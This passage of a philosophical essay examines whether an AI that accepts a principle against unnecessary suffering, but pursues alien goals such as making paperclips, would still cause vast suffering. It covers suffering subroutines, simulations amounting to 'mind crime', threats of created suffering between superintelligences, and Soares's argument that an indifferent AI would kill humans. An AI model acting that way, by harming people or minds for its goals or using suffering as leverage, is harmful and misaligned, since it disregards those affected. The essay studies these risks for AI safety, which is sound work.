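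Maitzen derives the rule from Kant's claim that it is wrong to use people merely as means. Many people find that claim attractive, but it is about how to treat people, and someone could fully understand the word "unnecessary" without believing it. It also gives monkeys little protection unless they count as beings that nobody may use merely as means, and Maitzen's own rule mentions only humans.

### Forbidding the worst suffering altogether

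The United Nations Convention Against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, states that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergencies, can justify torture. A government that could prove that only torture would prevent an attack would still have no right to use it. Banner's ban on the worst harms to animals is absolute in the same way.

The Convention defines torture narrowly, as severe pain that somebody inflicts intentionally, for a purpose such as getting information or punishing the victim, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. This makes the ban possible to obey, because an official can always refrain from torturing anyone, even if somebody else then tortures more people. A government also doesn't break the ban by building a road on which someone may burn to death.

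The same definition would miss most of what people fear from a paperclip maker, which might cause pain without intending it, as a by-product of its factories. To protect people from such an agent, the ban would have to cover severe suffering that an agent knowingly causes or risks, and it would then be harder to obey.

Some philosophers defend a threshold of this broader kind. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering describes a principle that the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed in 1979. It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means that someone else dies, is degraded or suffers unbearably. Ohlsson held that this principle always takes precedence over other considerations.

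In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) counts suffering as beyond compensation if the people experiencing it can't consent to it however hard they try, and judge, even if only for a moment, that no good could outweigh it. Animals can't make such judgements, so he compares the intensity of their suffering with that of human suffering that meets the test.

One of his examples is Dax Cowart, an American pilot. In 1973, Cowart and his father tried to start their car where a leaking pipeline had filled the air with propane. The explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him against his will for fourteen months, while he repeatedly said he wanted to die. He later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy, but he still thought the doctors should have let him die, because no happiness could make up for what he had been through.

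Stump uses painful medical treatment to support the opposite conclusion. She says that hospitals inflict immense suffering on some patients to give them a few more years, often with chronic pain, and that people think this is worthwhile. She therefore sees no reason why a great enough good could not outweigh even Auschwitz, although she doesn't know what that good would be. Cowart's case casts doubt on her premise, because he got the extra years and enjoyed them but still objected to the treatment. But his view doesn't settle the matter for everyone, and other patients are surely glad that their doctors persisted.

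Vinding recognises that judgements can conflict. Someone in ecstasy might feel that their joy outweighs any agony in the world, though Vinding doubts that anyone would still think so afterwards. He sides with the sufferer out of sympathy for whoever is worst off. This reason appeals to people who share that sympathy, but an agent could oppose unnecessary suffering without it.

### Where to draw the line

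Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* sets out a well-known objection to any threshold. One harm is *lexically worse* than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. Suppose a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius is lexically worse than being uncomfortably hot at 50. We can then compare the day at 500 degrees with ten days at 490, those ten days with a hundred at 480, and so on, making each period ten degrees cooler and ten times longer. After 45 steps, we reach 50 degrees for 10<sup>45</sup> days. If every step makes things worse, the mild discomfort at the end must be worse than the burning at the beginning, which contradicts the assumption that the burning is lexically worse.

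Vinding answers that the degrees measure heat, not experience. A moderately hot object can become unbearable if it stays against the skin long enough, so the person at 470 degrees isn't necessarily suffering less than the person at 480. This helps with the example, but the objection returns if we describe the steps by how bad they feel. In his earlier book, Vinding suggests that two very similar levels of suffering may have no ranking, even though a headache and torture clearly do. Or there may be a sharp boundary whose position nobody knows, so we can only assign a probability to each possible position.

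Either answer makes a threshold coherent, and people often don't need to know exactly where it is. Maitzen points out that we accept a person's complaint about being burned alive without asking exactly when pain becomes unacceptable. People trying to avoid cruelty can keep well away from the doubtful cases.

A paperclip maker would have no reason to stay well below the threshold, because the ban would allow any method that fell just short of it. An absolute ban places no limit on the amount of milder suffering, so the agent could cause endless toothache if that meant more paperclips. A threshold low enough to cover toothache would prevent this, but the ban would then begin to forbid ordinary life. Vinding accepts that, in theory, a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any length of suffering that the victim can endure. He adds that in practice intense pain usually becomes unbearable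 if it lasts, so it is best to avoid both.

Small risks make the line even harder to draw. Driving to a concert carries a tiny chance of trapping someone in a burning car. A defender of the threshold can allow an ambulance to take that risk, because its trip is meant to prevent suffering just as bad. The concert prevents nothing comparable, so to permit that drive the defender must say that some probabilities are too small to count. But an agent that acted a billion times a day could keep the risk of each action below the limit and still burn a great many people. Limiting the agent's total risk would be better, but whoever set that limit would be deciding how much severe suffering the agent may cause for the sake of its other goals.

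Someone can accept the principle against unnecessary suffering without accepting a threshold, since a threshold forbids some suffering even when it is necessary. For example, an official who tortures a prisoner because nothing else will work can sincerely agree that unnecessary torture is wrong.

### Only worse suffering can justify suffering

Vinding compares torturing someone so that billions of people can enjoy watching it on television with torturing someone to save a crowd from even worse torture. He thinks the first is wrong however many people watch, but that the second could plausibly be right. Derek Parfit called a related principle "clearly true": a benefit to someone who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burden, unless the burdened person loves the one who benefits.

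Knutsson and Vinding hold that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating anything good. They also find it plausible that nothing is good for its own sake. On that view, empty space has no flaws and a life can at best be free of them, so adding happiness to a life without problems doesn't improve it. Many people accept the first claim without the second, since they think happiness is good but less urgent than relief from agony.

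In its strictest form, the view is *negative utilitarianism*, which requires agents to minimise total suffering. The earlier formula for gratuitous suffering then omits V, the measure of how well an option serves the agent's other goals. An option's gratuitous suffering is its total S minus the lowest S of any available option, where S includes all the suffering the agent could have prevented. Of the three ways to make a product, method B is now forbidden, and all 900,000 units of suffering it causes are gratuitous, since C causes none. But if the agent could use C's steel and energy to prevent ten units of suffering elsewhere, then C also involves ten gratuitous units, and the agent must stop making the product.

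This version therefore covers suffering that an agent allows as well as suffering it causes, and Vinding argues that it should. Few people would accept a hundred dollars for an hour of somebody's torture, but most would think it less serious to keep a hundred dollars that could have prevented such an hour, although the result is practically the same. This comparison seriously challenges ordinary morality, but including allowed suffering also makes the view extremely demanding. As long as they could prevent any suffering, people would be permitted to practise the piano only if it helped them prevent more suffering later.

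The view has no difficulty with conflicts between victims or with small risks, because an agent chooses whatever leads to the least expected suffering. The officer should send the soldier ahead, and everyone should have the rubella vaccine if it prevents more suffering than it causes. But for the same reason, a negative utilitarian agent may cause enormous suffering. If torturing 900,000 people were the only way to save 900,001 from the same torture, the agent would have to do it. The view could also permit the hay fever experiment, because if a billion people took the tablets, the drowsiness they avoided might add up to more suffering than five hundred monkeys could feel in a month. Vinding would rule this out by treating the monkeys' pain as lexically worse than any number of mild discomforts, which brings back the problem of where to draw the line.

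The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that negative utilitarians would, absurdly, rather create nothing than create billions of ecstatic people if one of them would briefly have toothache. Knutsson and Vinding stress that most views of this family are mainly concerned with severe suffering, and a view that ignored toothache would avoid this objection. It would still face the objection if one of the billions were burned alive. Vinding accepts that his principle implies it would have been better if the world had never existed.

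Critics also say that such views imply we should kill everyone painlessly, because that would prevent all future suffering. Knutsson and Vinding reply that this applies to fewer views than people suppose. One can hold that only preventing suffering could justify causing it and also believe that people have a right not to be killed, which limits what an agent may do to reduce suffering. This combination is much safer than negative utilitarianism, but the right to life doesn't follow from a concern about suffering, so an agent could share the concern and reject the right.

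Vinding argues against violence on the practical ground that anyone who wants to reduce suffering will almost certainly do better by cooperating with others. That is good advice for human reformers, who need other people's help and can't be sure they are right. An agent powerful enough to succeed without help would have less reason to follow it.

Vinding also argues that consistency requires us to care about everyone's suffering. My future pain lies outside my present experience just as yours does, so if I have a reason to prevent mine, I have the same reason to prevent yours. The argument has some force for anyone who wants to avoid future pain, but a paperclip maker that never feels pain has no such concern to extend to others. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that everyone's suffering counts. Vinding treats the claim that nothing else can outweigh suffering as a separate premise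 and admits that it is harder to establish.

Vinding supports it by imagining two rooms. In one, the greatest scientists who will ever live are making discoveries that have no practical use. In the other, a person burns for as long as the scientists continue. He thinks the scientists should stop at once, whatever they are about to learn, and most people would probably agree. If the first room contained machines making paperclips, a paperclip maker would leave them running. It could still sincerely say that the burning would be unnecessary if the machines could run without it.

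## Whether an agent with alien goals would have any use for suffering

Making paperclips does not normally require burning anyone. The story of the two rooms assumes that ending the suffering would mean making fewer paperclips, but in a real factory there would have to be some reason for this. If there never was one, a paperclip maker could avoid causing any suffering without losing anything it wanted. Even the waste-only reading would then require it to avoid causing suffering, so the weakness of the principle would hardly matter.

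An agent with alien goals might allow suffering it has no use for because preventing it would take resources the agent wants. For example, smoke from its factory might choke people who live nearby, and a filter would use up steel. Writers on advanced AI have also suggested that suffering itself could be useful to an agent that doesn't value it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss workers that feel pain, simulations of beings that suffer, and threats against agents that care about suffering.

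### Workers that feel pain

An agent with large plans would need many workers, some with bodies and others only programs. In 2011 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, coined the phrase *suffering subroutines* for processes that do a job inside a larger system and may suffer while doing it. Sotala and Gloor explain why an agent might build them. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, as when an animal pulls its foot out of a fire and avoids fires afterwards. Since pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If it is also the most efficient way to control a robot, an agent that didn't mind suffering would have reason to build robots that feel pain.

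These workers might have little to enjoy in return. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggested that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage open-ended activities like play, through which people build skills and friendships. Sotala and Gloor infer that an agent that met all its workers' needs and wanted to stay in control of them might give them fear without joy. This is quite a leap from human psychology to software, but it shows that pain and pleasure needn't occur together.

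Tomasik defends the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), where an imaginary sceptic asks why the parts of an AI wouldn't be dumb components. He answers with the global workspace theory of consciousness. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and consciousness is the broadcasting of the winner's information to all the others, which then update their memories and plans. Tomasik imagines an AI that splits a physics problem among competing teams of programs, gives more computing power to the teams with the best results, and announces each discovery to the rest. Such a system might have something like experiences. Each discovery might come as a small pleasure, or the teams might be in constant discomfort that a discovery briefly relieves.

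No one can suffer here unless a computer can have experiences. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that a computer can if it carries out the right computations, a view they call the substrate-independence thesis. They also think significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, which presumably excludes a thermostat but might not exclude a skilled robot.

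To suffer, a worker must also have experiences that feel bad, and it could be conscious without feeling pleasure or pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that a being suffers only if it is conscious, experiences the state as its own, finds the state unpleasant, and cannot doubt that it is unpleasant. Tomasik considers this too narrow. A depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as their own, and someone who has just stepped on a sharp object may be unsure whether it hurts. These are good counterexamples, though both involve creatures that meet Metzinger's conditions most of the time. Tomasik himself thinks that all systems are at least marginally conscious, and that any information that produces avoidance could count as unpleasant in a broad sense.

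Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely an agent indifferent to suffering is to create large numbers of them. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as Metzinger believes, most workers would probably lack one and so be unable to suffer.

Suppose some workers do suffer. On the waste-only reading, their pain is necessary if every painless design is even slightly slower, less reliable or more expensive.

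### Simulations that suffer

Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. An AI that had to deal with humans would want to predict them, and might run simulations detailed enough to be conscious. It could put the simulated people in various situations, see how they reacted, and then delete them. Sotala and Gloor add that it might also simulate the history of life on Earth to work out how often intelligence evolves and whether to expect other civilisations. This could recreate hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

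Almost any goal could give an agent a reason to run detailed simulations, which might contain beings that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a survey of possible causes of suffering on a cosmic scale, notes that many kinds of civilisation would have an incentive to run such simulations because accurate forecasts help with complex planning. Even an agent that only wanted to make paperclips would have this incentive if it feared a rival in another galaxy.

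Bostrom and Shulman hold that if the right computations are enough for consciousness, a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and its pain would be real. They also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once.

It is harder to judge whether less detailed models suffer. An actor can play a grieving father without grieving, and Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor could do the same. But they warn that a digital "method actor" might model the character in such detail that the model suffered while the actor felt fine.

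The agent might need the suffering in a simulation to get accurate results, as in Fox's example of research into pain. If the AI removed fear from its simulated gazelles, it would learn only how fearless gazelles evolve. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, agents might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate or to save time and effort. On the waste-only reading, either reason is enough to keep the suffering from counting as gratuitous.

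That reading would still forbid some simulations. An agent that had stored a simulation's results would have no reason to run an identical one, unless keeping the results took more resources than running it again. It would also have to stop a simulation once it had its answer, since continuing would waste computation anyway. And it might rarely need to simulate a whole person, because an efficient model could calculate how likely people are to respond in various ways without reproducing anyone's full mind. For example, it could predict whether people will buy umbrellas when it rains without knowing what it is like to get wet.

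A simplified model might still contain enough detail to be conscious, and nobody knows how much is enough. A cautious agent could look for a test that labels any program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and run only the programs it clears. A test that always answered "don't know" would be safe but useless. To be useful, the test would have to clear some programs complicated enough to predict people. The agent might also try to learn what humans mean by "person" by predicting what they would say after long reflection, but those predictions could themselves create the minds it was trying to avoid creating.

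### Threats

Suffering can also be useful to one agent because another agent objects to it. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence whose opponent cares about suffering. The superintelligence might try to make the opponent give way by creating suffering minds or threatening to.

Whether suffering is useful as a threat depends entirely on the values of the agent being threatened. Threatening to make someone else suffer would not sway an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Sotala and Gloor point out that this creates a problem for their own proposal to give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal turns out to be unsafe. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences would have a reason to cause suffering whenever they wanted something from that AI.

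A threat causes suffering only if the threatened minds can suffer and the agent acts on it. An opponent might give way merely because it believed the threat, so a convincing bluff could replace a real threat without causing suffering. If a threat succeeds, the agent has no need to carry it out. Much of the suffering would therefore come from threats that had already failed, when carrying them out could no longer win the dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out that such conflicts leave all sides worse off than a compromise would have, so a rational agent has a reason to avoid them. Humans have the same reason to avoid wars but still fight them.

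On the waste-only reading, carrying out a failed threat would be gratuitous unless it benefited the agent in some other way, such as by making its next threat more believable. An agent known to accept the principle might find it harder to make threats, because its opponents could expect it not to cause suffering when it had nothing to gain.

### Suffering as part of the end

In all these cases, the agent would give up the suffering if something else worked equally well, but other agents would not. Suppose one judge has thieves flogged to deter others, while another does it because he thinks they deserve to suffer. The first judge uses suffering as a means, so he could switch to fines if they deterred people equally well. The second could not, because the thieves' suffering is part of his goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the second judge's attitude is common and appears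 throughout history.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate points about metaethics, describes a society built around an end of this kind. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human spaceship meet crystalline aliens that eat almost all their young. A parent may have a hundred children, of which only one survives. The parents love their children, who are small but have full-sized brains and can talk. The children protest and scream as the adults eat them.

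The ship's expert on alien psychology thinks the custom began when the aliens' ancestors took up farming and could not grow enough food for all their young. Tribes that ate most of the children could take better care of the rest, and they punished parents who hid a child or went easy on their own. At that stage, eating children was a means of raising the survivors. The aliens now have the technology to limit births but choose not to, because the sacrifice has become an end in itself. They regard it as the central truth of life, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

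Later in the story, a third species proposes that the aliens eat their children before they become sentient. The children would still flee, scream and even object in simple sentences, but they would have no self-awareness. If the aliens cared only about eating, this would satisfy them without causing pain. The third species expects them to refuse and plans to use force. Presumably they would refuse because giving up a child that isn't aware of anything is not much of a sacrifice.

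Even here, the principle might prevent some suffering. The ship's engineer concludes that a child's brain is a hard crystal that takes about a month to digest, and that the child is probably in great pain throughout. The sacrifice doesn't seem to require that month of pain. If the aliens accepted the waste-only reading and could easily destroy the brain after swallowing the child, they would have to do so. They could then continue to eat their children and sincerely say that they opposed unnecessary suffering.

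A paperclip maker has no goal that calls for suffering, and few artificial agents are likely to acquire one by chance. The guide argues that most possible goals would leave an agent indifferent to suffering, so an AI whose training fails completely will probably be indifferent. Training that almost succeeds may be more dangerous, because it teaches the machine to pay attention to suffering, and one error could then make it cause suffering rather than prevent it. A much less serious reversal happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

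Yudkowsky has suggested building AI systems that contain no complete description of human values, so that reversing their goals would not lead to anything worse than death. Sotala and Gloor think this would also make extortion less likely. But a machine that knew too little about human values to recognise suffering could not apply the principle against gratuitous suffering.

An agent may also reject a painless substitute without wanting anyone to suffer. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetic in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper sexual dreams. They wanted to protect propriety and did not value the pain itself, but they also did not see a painless birth as the same result with less suffering. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to ends like this one.

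### "Not evil, just lazy"

There is a good case that a capable agent would cause very little suffering. West (2017) argues in *An argument for why the future may be good* that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They cause suffering because it is the easiest way to get something else, and the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering. As technology improves, people should therefore move towards painless methods even if their values stay the same. Farmers crowd animals into sheds because this is the cheapest way to produce meat. If companies could grow meat from cells more cheaply, the same wish to save money would end this practice. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in this way.

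In some respects the argument is more persuasive for a paperclip maker than for people. A paperclip maker has no taste for traditional meat, no desire for revenge and no pride in doing things the old way, so it would switch to a more efficient method as soon as it found one. A very intelligent agent should also find such methods sooner than humans do. Pain can also make workers less productive. A person with toothache works badly, and a robot in agony might too. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a strong reason to remove anything from its workers that doesn't help them work.

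Even people who take the danger seriously make large concessions here. Tomasik expects an AI's workers to enjoy working as hard as possible. He explains that humans evolved to dislike exertion because it uses energy, whereas a designer would make a robot want to do exactly the job it was built for. He thinks more sophisticated workers might still feel mild unpleasantness when their efforts were fruitless. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be "more practicable" to make digital minds that can achieve important goals without suffering than to spare humans or animals suffering in similar situations.

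The historical evidence for West's argument is mixed. The pursuit of efficiency also produced factory farming, and humans slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to figures cited by Sotala and Gloor. Better ships enabled traders to carry nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. Painless methods may eventually be the most efficient, but cruel methods have been more efficient for long periods. West does not consider the argument a decisive answer to worries about enormous future suffering, and accepts that efficiency could still lead to suffering in, for example, computer games with conscious characters.

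West also relies on people usually being willing to go to a little trouble to prevent suffering. Such people will choose a painless method even if it is slightly worse than the cruel one. An agent that follows the waste-only reading would go to no trouble, so it would choose the painless method only if that method were at least as good.

Bostrom has suggested that a painless method might not work as well. In a future economy where most workers are computer copies of human brains, anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's prediction depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide. West's argument depends on this too. Sotala and Gloor also cite research suggesting that bad experiences affect people more strongly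 than good ones. If so, pain might be an unusually effective way to control copies of human minds. But an agent that could design its own workers would not be limited to human psychology for long.

### Whether pain is replaceable as a control signal

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed that minds could run on "gradients of bliss". Such a mind would always feel good, and would avoid damage because damage made it feel less good. The alternative would be gradients of agony, in which a mind could at best feel some relief.

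An example shows why the first kind might work as well as the second. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error, and its designer scores three ways of lifting a crate at −10, −5 and −1. The robot learns to use the third. If the designer adds 11 to every score, they become 1, 6 and 10, and the robot still learns to use the third, because only the differences between the scores affect its choice.

The designer does have to be careful when jobs vary in length. Suppose each hour of work scores −1, and a job can take two hours or five. The totals are −2 and −5, so the robot learns to work quickly. If the designer adds 2 points for each hour worked, the totals become 2 and 5, and the robot learns to work slowly. To correct this, the designer can add 2 points for every hour of a five-hour shift, including any hours left after the job is done. The fast robot then earns 8 and the slow one 5, so working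 quickly again scores 3 points more.

Nobody knows what makes a state feel bad. If a robot suffers only when its score is below zero, the designer could prevent suffering by adding points to every score, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. If a robot instead suffers when it does worse than it expected, adding points would not help, because a robot that expects 10 and gets 6 falls just as far short as one that expects −1 and gets −5. Any robot that learned from its mistakes might then suffer a little. The designer could train one robot and copy it after it had stopped learning, but this would work only if the job never changed. And if Tomasik is right that any information that produces avoidance might count as unpleasant, a robot that can protect itself from damage might never be entirely free of suffering.

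Evidence from living things is hard to interpret. Tomasik notes that sentience may have evolved more than once, which would suggest that it is useful and fairly easy to evolve. But evolution can only modify existing animals a little at a time, so a useful trait needn't be the best solution. People who are born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing. This shows that humans need some warning of injury, but not that the warning has to hurt. A warning light might be a poor replacement for pain in humans, who can ignore it when busy, but a designer could make a machine give the warning as much priority as an animal gives to a burn.

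Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and computational basis of suffering. This would help to settle the question, because engineers who knew which feature of a mind made it suffer could try to build two workers that differed only in that feature and compare how fast they learned, how often they damaged themselves and how much energy they used. If the painless worker did just as well at a wide range of jobs, West's argument would look much stronger. If it always did slightly worse, a paperclip maker would not use it, though a kind person probably would.

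The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that if it is very easy to design minds that don't suffer, large-scale suffering among digital workers is unlikely by default. That seems right for agents with any real concern about suffering.

### Indifferent agents and agents that accept the principle

Most of this literature is about agents that are indifferent to suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe how attempts to give a superintelligence human values might fail, leaving it with no reason of its own to avoid suffering. It would then create suffering workers or simulations whenever they furthered its goals. It might also create suffering that didn't further its goals, because it would never check whether a design suffered. If two designs served its goals equally well, it could easily pick the one that suffered more.

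An agent that accepts the principle has to check whether a painless design would work as well as a painful one, at least when checking takes no resources, and has to choose the painless design if the two are equally good. An agent might choose a design for its workers once and then build a trillion of them, so this one choice could spare a trillion minds from suffering. Tomasik similarly says that humane concerns could make a meaningful difference if gradients of bliss and gradients of agony could do roughly the same work. Predictions about indifferent agents may therefore exaggerate how much suffering an agent that accepts the principle would cause. But if the painful design is even slightly better, both kinds of agent will choose it.

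An agent might also accept the principle but not apply it to most of the victims. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that cares only about humans, or about minds that sufficiently resemble them. It could sincerely condemn unnecessary suffering and never think to apply the word "suffering" to its own software. Alice asks Tomasik why she shouldn't care only about humans and perhaps some animals. He replies that she can, but that if she cares about certain processes in animals, she needs to explain why the same processes don't matter elsewhere. This is a reasonable challenge to Alice because she already cares about animals, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that had never cared about any creature's pain.

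Even an agent that cares about every mind that can suffer might still create suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a utilitarian superintelligence that would prefer its workers not to suffer, but builds ones that do because it would lose too much by waiting for a better design.

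## How much protection a small concern for suffering would give

On the waste-only reading, a paperclip maker will not give up one paperclip to stop a trillion workers from suffering. Few people are that strict about anything they care about. If painless methods usually work almost as well as painful ones, an agent might need only a very slight concern for suffering to choose them. This is the most hopeful reply to the argument that the principle forbids only waste, and simple arithmetic shows when it succeeds.

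### A weight in place of a tie-break

Suppose an agent chooses the option with the highest value of V − wS. As before, V measures how well the option serves the agent's other goals, and S is the amount of suffering. The weight the agent gives to each unit of suffering is w, measured in units of V.

In the earlier example, method B yields 100 units of product with 900,000 units of suffering, and method C yields 99.99 units with none. If the agent gives each unit of suffering a weight of w, B scores 100 − 900,000w and C scores 99.99. The agent chooses C if w is greater than 0.01/900,000, or about 1.1 in 100 million. At that threshold, the agent would give up a unit of product only to prevent at least 90 million units of suffering. An agent that cared only slightly more would prevent all the suffering in the example, even though its level of concern still sounds callous.

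An agent that gives suffering some weight also responds to small improvements in painless methods. If C yielded 99.9999 units, a tie-breaking agent would still ignore it, but the weight needed to choose it would fall to about 1.1 in 10 billion. A weight can also give the agent a reason to look for gentler methods. To an agent with a weight of one in a million, the suffering in B is as bad as losing 0.9 units of product. If that agent didn't yet know about C, it would give up 0.1 units to search for a method like it, provided the search had more than about an 11 per cent chance of finding C. If the lazy farmer, who counted saving effort among his goals, had such a weight, saving effort would no longer always justify causing suffering.

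A weight below the threshold has very little effect. With a weight of one in 100 million, B scores 99.991, so the agent prefers it to C. The agent would also refuse to prevent half the suffering for half the loss to its other goals, because the loss per unit of suffering prevented would be the same. An agent whose concern for suffering is nine-tenths of the threshold may therefore behave just like one that considers suffering only to break ties.

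It is also hard to say whether 1.1 in 100 million is a small weight, because the units are invented. A decent person might have a weight that low if one unit of suffering were a second of mild itching, but hardly anyone would if it were a year of agony. The threshold is the amount of product the agent loses for each unit of suffering it prevents, and nobody knows how large that loss would be for a real agent with advanced technology. If painless methods reduced output by one per cent rather than a hundredth of one per cent, the agent would need a weight a hundred times greater to choose them.

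### Whether growing richer makes mercy cheaper

How much an agent values additional output determines whether it becomes more willing to use a painless method as it grows richer. Suppose it builds more factories like the first and must use the same method, B or C, in all of them.

An agent with *constant returns* values every extra unit of product equally, however many it already has. With a thousand factories, it would give up 10 units by switching to C and prevent 900 million units of suffering. Both figures are a thousand times larger than before, so the threshold is the same. If the agent's weight on suffering is too low to make it switch when it has one factory, it will still be too low when its factories fill a galaxy and the suffering is enormous.

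An agent with *diminishing returns* values each extra unit less than the one before. Suppose V rises by one each time output doubles. Switching to C reduces this agent's output by one ten-thousandth, which lowers V by about 0.00014 at any scale. But switching prevents more suffering with each added factory, so the required weight on suffering falls.

| Factories | Suffering if all use B | Weight needed with constant returns | Weight needed with diminishing returns |
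|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 1.1 in 100 million | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 1.1 in 100 million | 1.6 in 10 trillion |
| 1 million | 900 billion | 1.1 in 100 million | 1.6 in 10 quadrillion |

The two agents measure V differently, so only the change down each column means anything.

An agent that wants only a limited amount needs even less concern for suffering. Suppose it has no use for more than 1,000 units. With eleven factories, B would yield 1,100 units and C would yield 1,099.89. Both are more than enough, so any weight on suffering above zero would lead the agent to choose C. Even a tie-breaking agent would do so, unless it wanted the surplus as insurance.

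Growth can also help when returns are constant, if the painless method only requires one-off research. Suppose the agent could put 1,000 units into research and then run its factories painlessly with no loss of output. With one factory, it would need a weight of about 1.1 in a thousand to find the research worthwhile. With a million factories, it would need only about 1.1 in a billion. Growth therefore helps if painless workers are hard to design but work just as well once designed, though not if they are always slightly slower.

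These calculations assume that the agent's concern grows in proportion to the amount of suffering, but human concern doesn't. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who list "our numbness to the suffering of great numbers" among the failings evolution left us with. If each doubling of suffering troubled the agent with diminishing returns by the same additional amount, growing from one factory to a million would only halve the weight it needed to place on suffering.

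Forethought considers a similar hope about people. Most people's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, while a wish to do good can absorb almost any amount of money. So someone who became millions of times richer might spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only weakly. Forethought replies that people will spend great wealth on whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy, and these needn't be altruistic. A person might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or a collection of galaxies. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion their $16 trillion or so in wealth would earn each year at a 5 per cent return.

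The reply seems right, and it applies even more clearly to a paperclip maker, whose main goal is as hard to satisfy as a goal can be. An agent may also have some wants that it can satisfy and others that it can't. As such an agent gained resources, it would at first sacrifice less of what it wanted by showing mercy, but once it had satisfied the wants it could, it would behave like an agent with constant returns.

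### A utilitarian in a hurry

Caring a lot about suffering may not be enough either, if the agent would have to give up too much to prevent it. Classical utilitarians give suffering great weight. As Sotala and Gloor describe the theory, 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives may be exactly as bad as 10<sup>20</sup> happy ones are good. Yet the utilitarian superintelligence in their example builds robots that suffer, because it would lose too much by waiting for a better design.

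Sotala and Gloor use an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential human lives. At that rate, a day spent finding a painless design for the robots would lose about 8.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> lives. Suppose the first fleet needs a trillion robots, and each one's existence would be as bad as a happy human life is good. The agent would then accept a delay of at most a hundredth of a second to spare them all.

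They attribute the estimate to Bostrom, but *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives slightly different figures. Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Each second of delay then loses over 10<sup>13</sup> lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. With the lower figure, the robots' suffering would justify waiting a tenth of a second, and with the higher one, practically no time.

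An agent doesn't need alien goals to reach this conclusion, since it follows from classical utilitarianism, a familiar human theory. The agent doesn't need to be a utilitarian either. Bostrom points out that people who value friendship, beauty or noble character would also consider the delay an enormous loss, as long as they count every life equally and don't discount the future. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares utilitarians to paperclip makers, since a powerful enough utilitarian would also have a reason to take people apart and rearrange their atoms to produce more pleasure.

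The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the agent could launch the robots, keep looking for a painless design, and send it to them by radio. The search would hardly delay anything, and the robots might suffer for only days. Replacing their minds might take a lot of resources, but a utilitarian would have a strong reason to try.

The calculation also changes if the robots are permanent. Suppose there would eventually be 10<sup>23</sup> of them, as many as the people in Bostrom's lower estimate. Preventing their suffering would then justify a delay of up to a billion seconds, about 32 years. A utilitarian who wants to avoid delay is therefore most dangerous to a small first wave of workers who make a much larger future possible.

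Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he calculates that lowering the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, lowering the risk by about three chances in a trillion would justify a day's delay. If miserable robots were even slightly more likely to malfunction, the agent should wait, mainly to protect the future rather than to spare the robots.

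Even so, a day is a tiny fraction of the time available, but a utilitarian with no safety reason to wait won't give it up to spare a trillion robots from suffering. An agent that cared about the fraction of the future it lost, rather than the number of lives, could easily give up the day. Sotala and Gloor add that their utilitarian has no interest in cooperating with agents who hold other values, many of whom would object strongly to the robots' suffering.

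### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Whether an artificial intelligence would care even slightly about suffering depends partly on its training. AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have debated the closely related question of whether a superintelligence would care enough about humans to leave them alive.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. It could burn living things for energy, it might use up the Sun's light and leave the Earth to freeze, and it would not want humans to build a rival. He compares people to horses, which became much rarer after the invention of the car and remain only because some humans like them.

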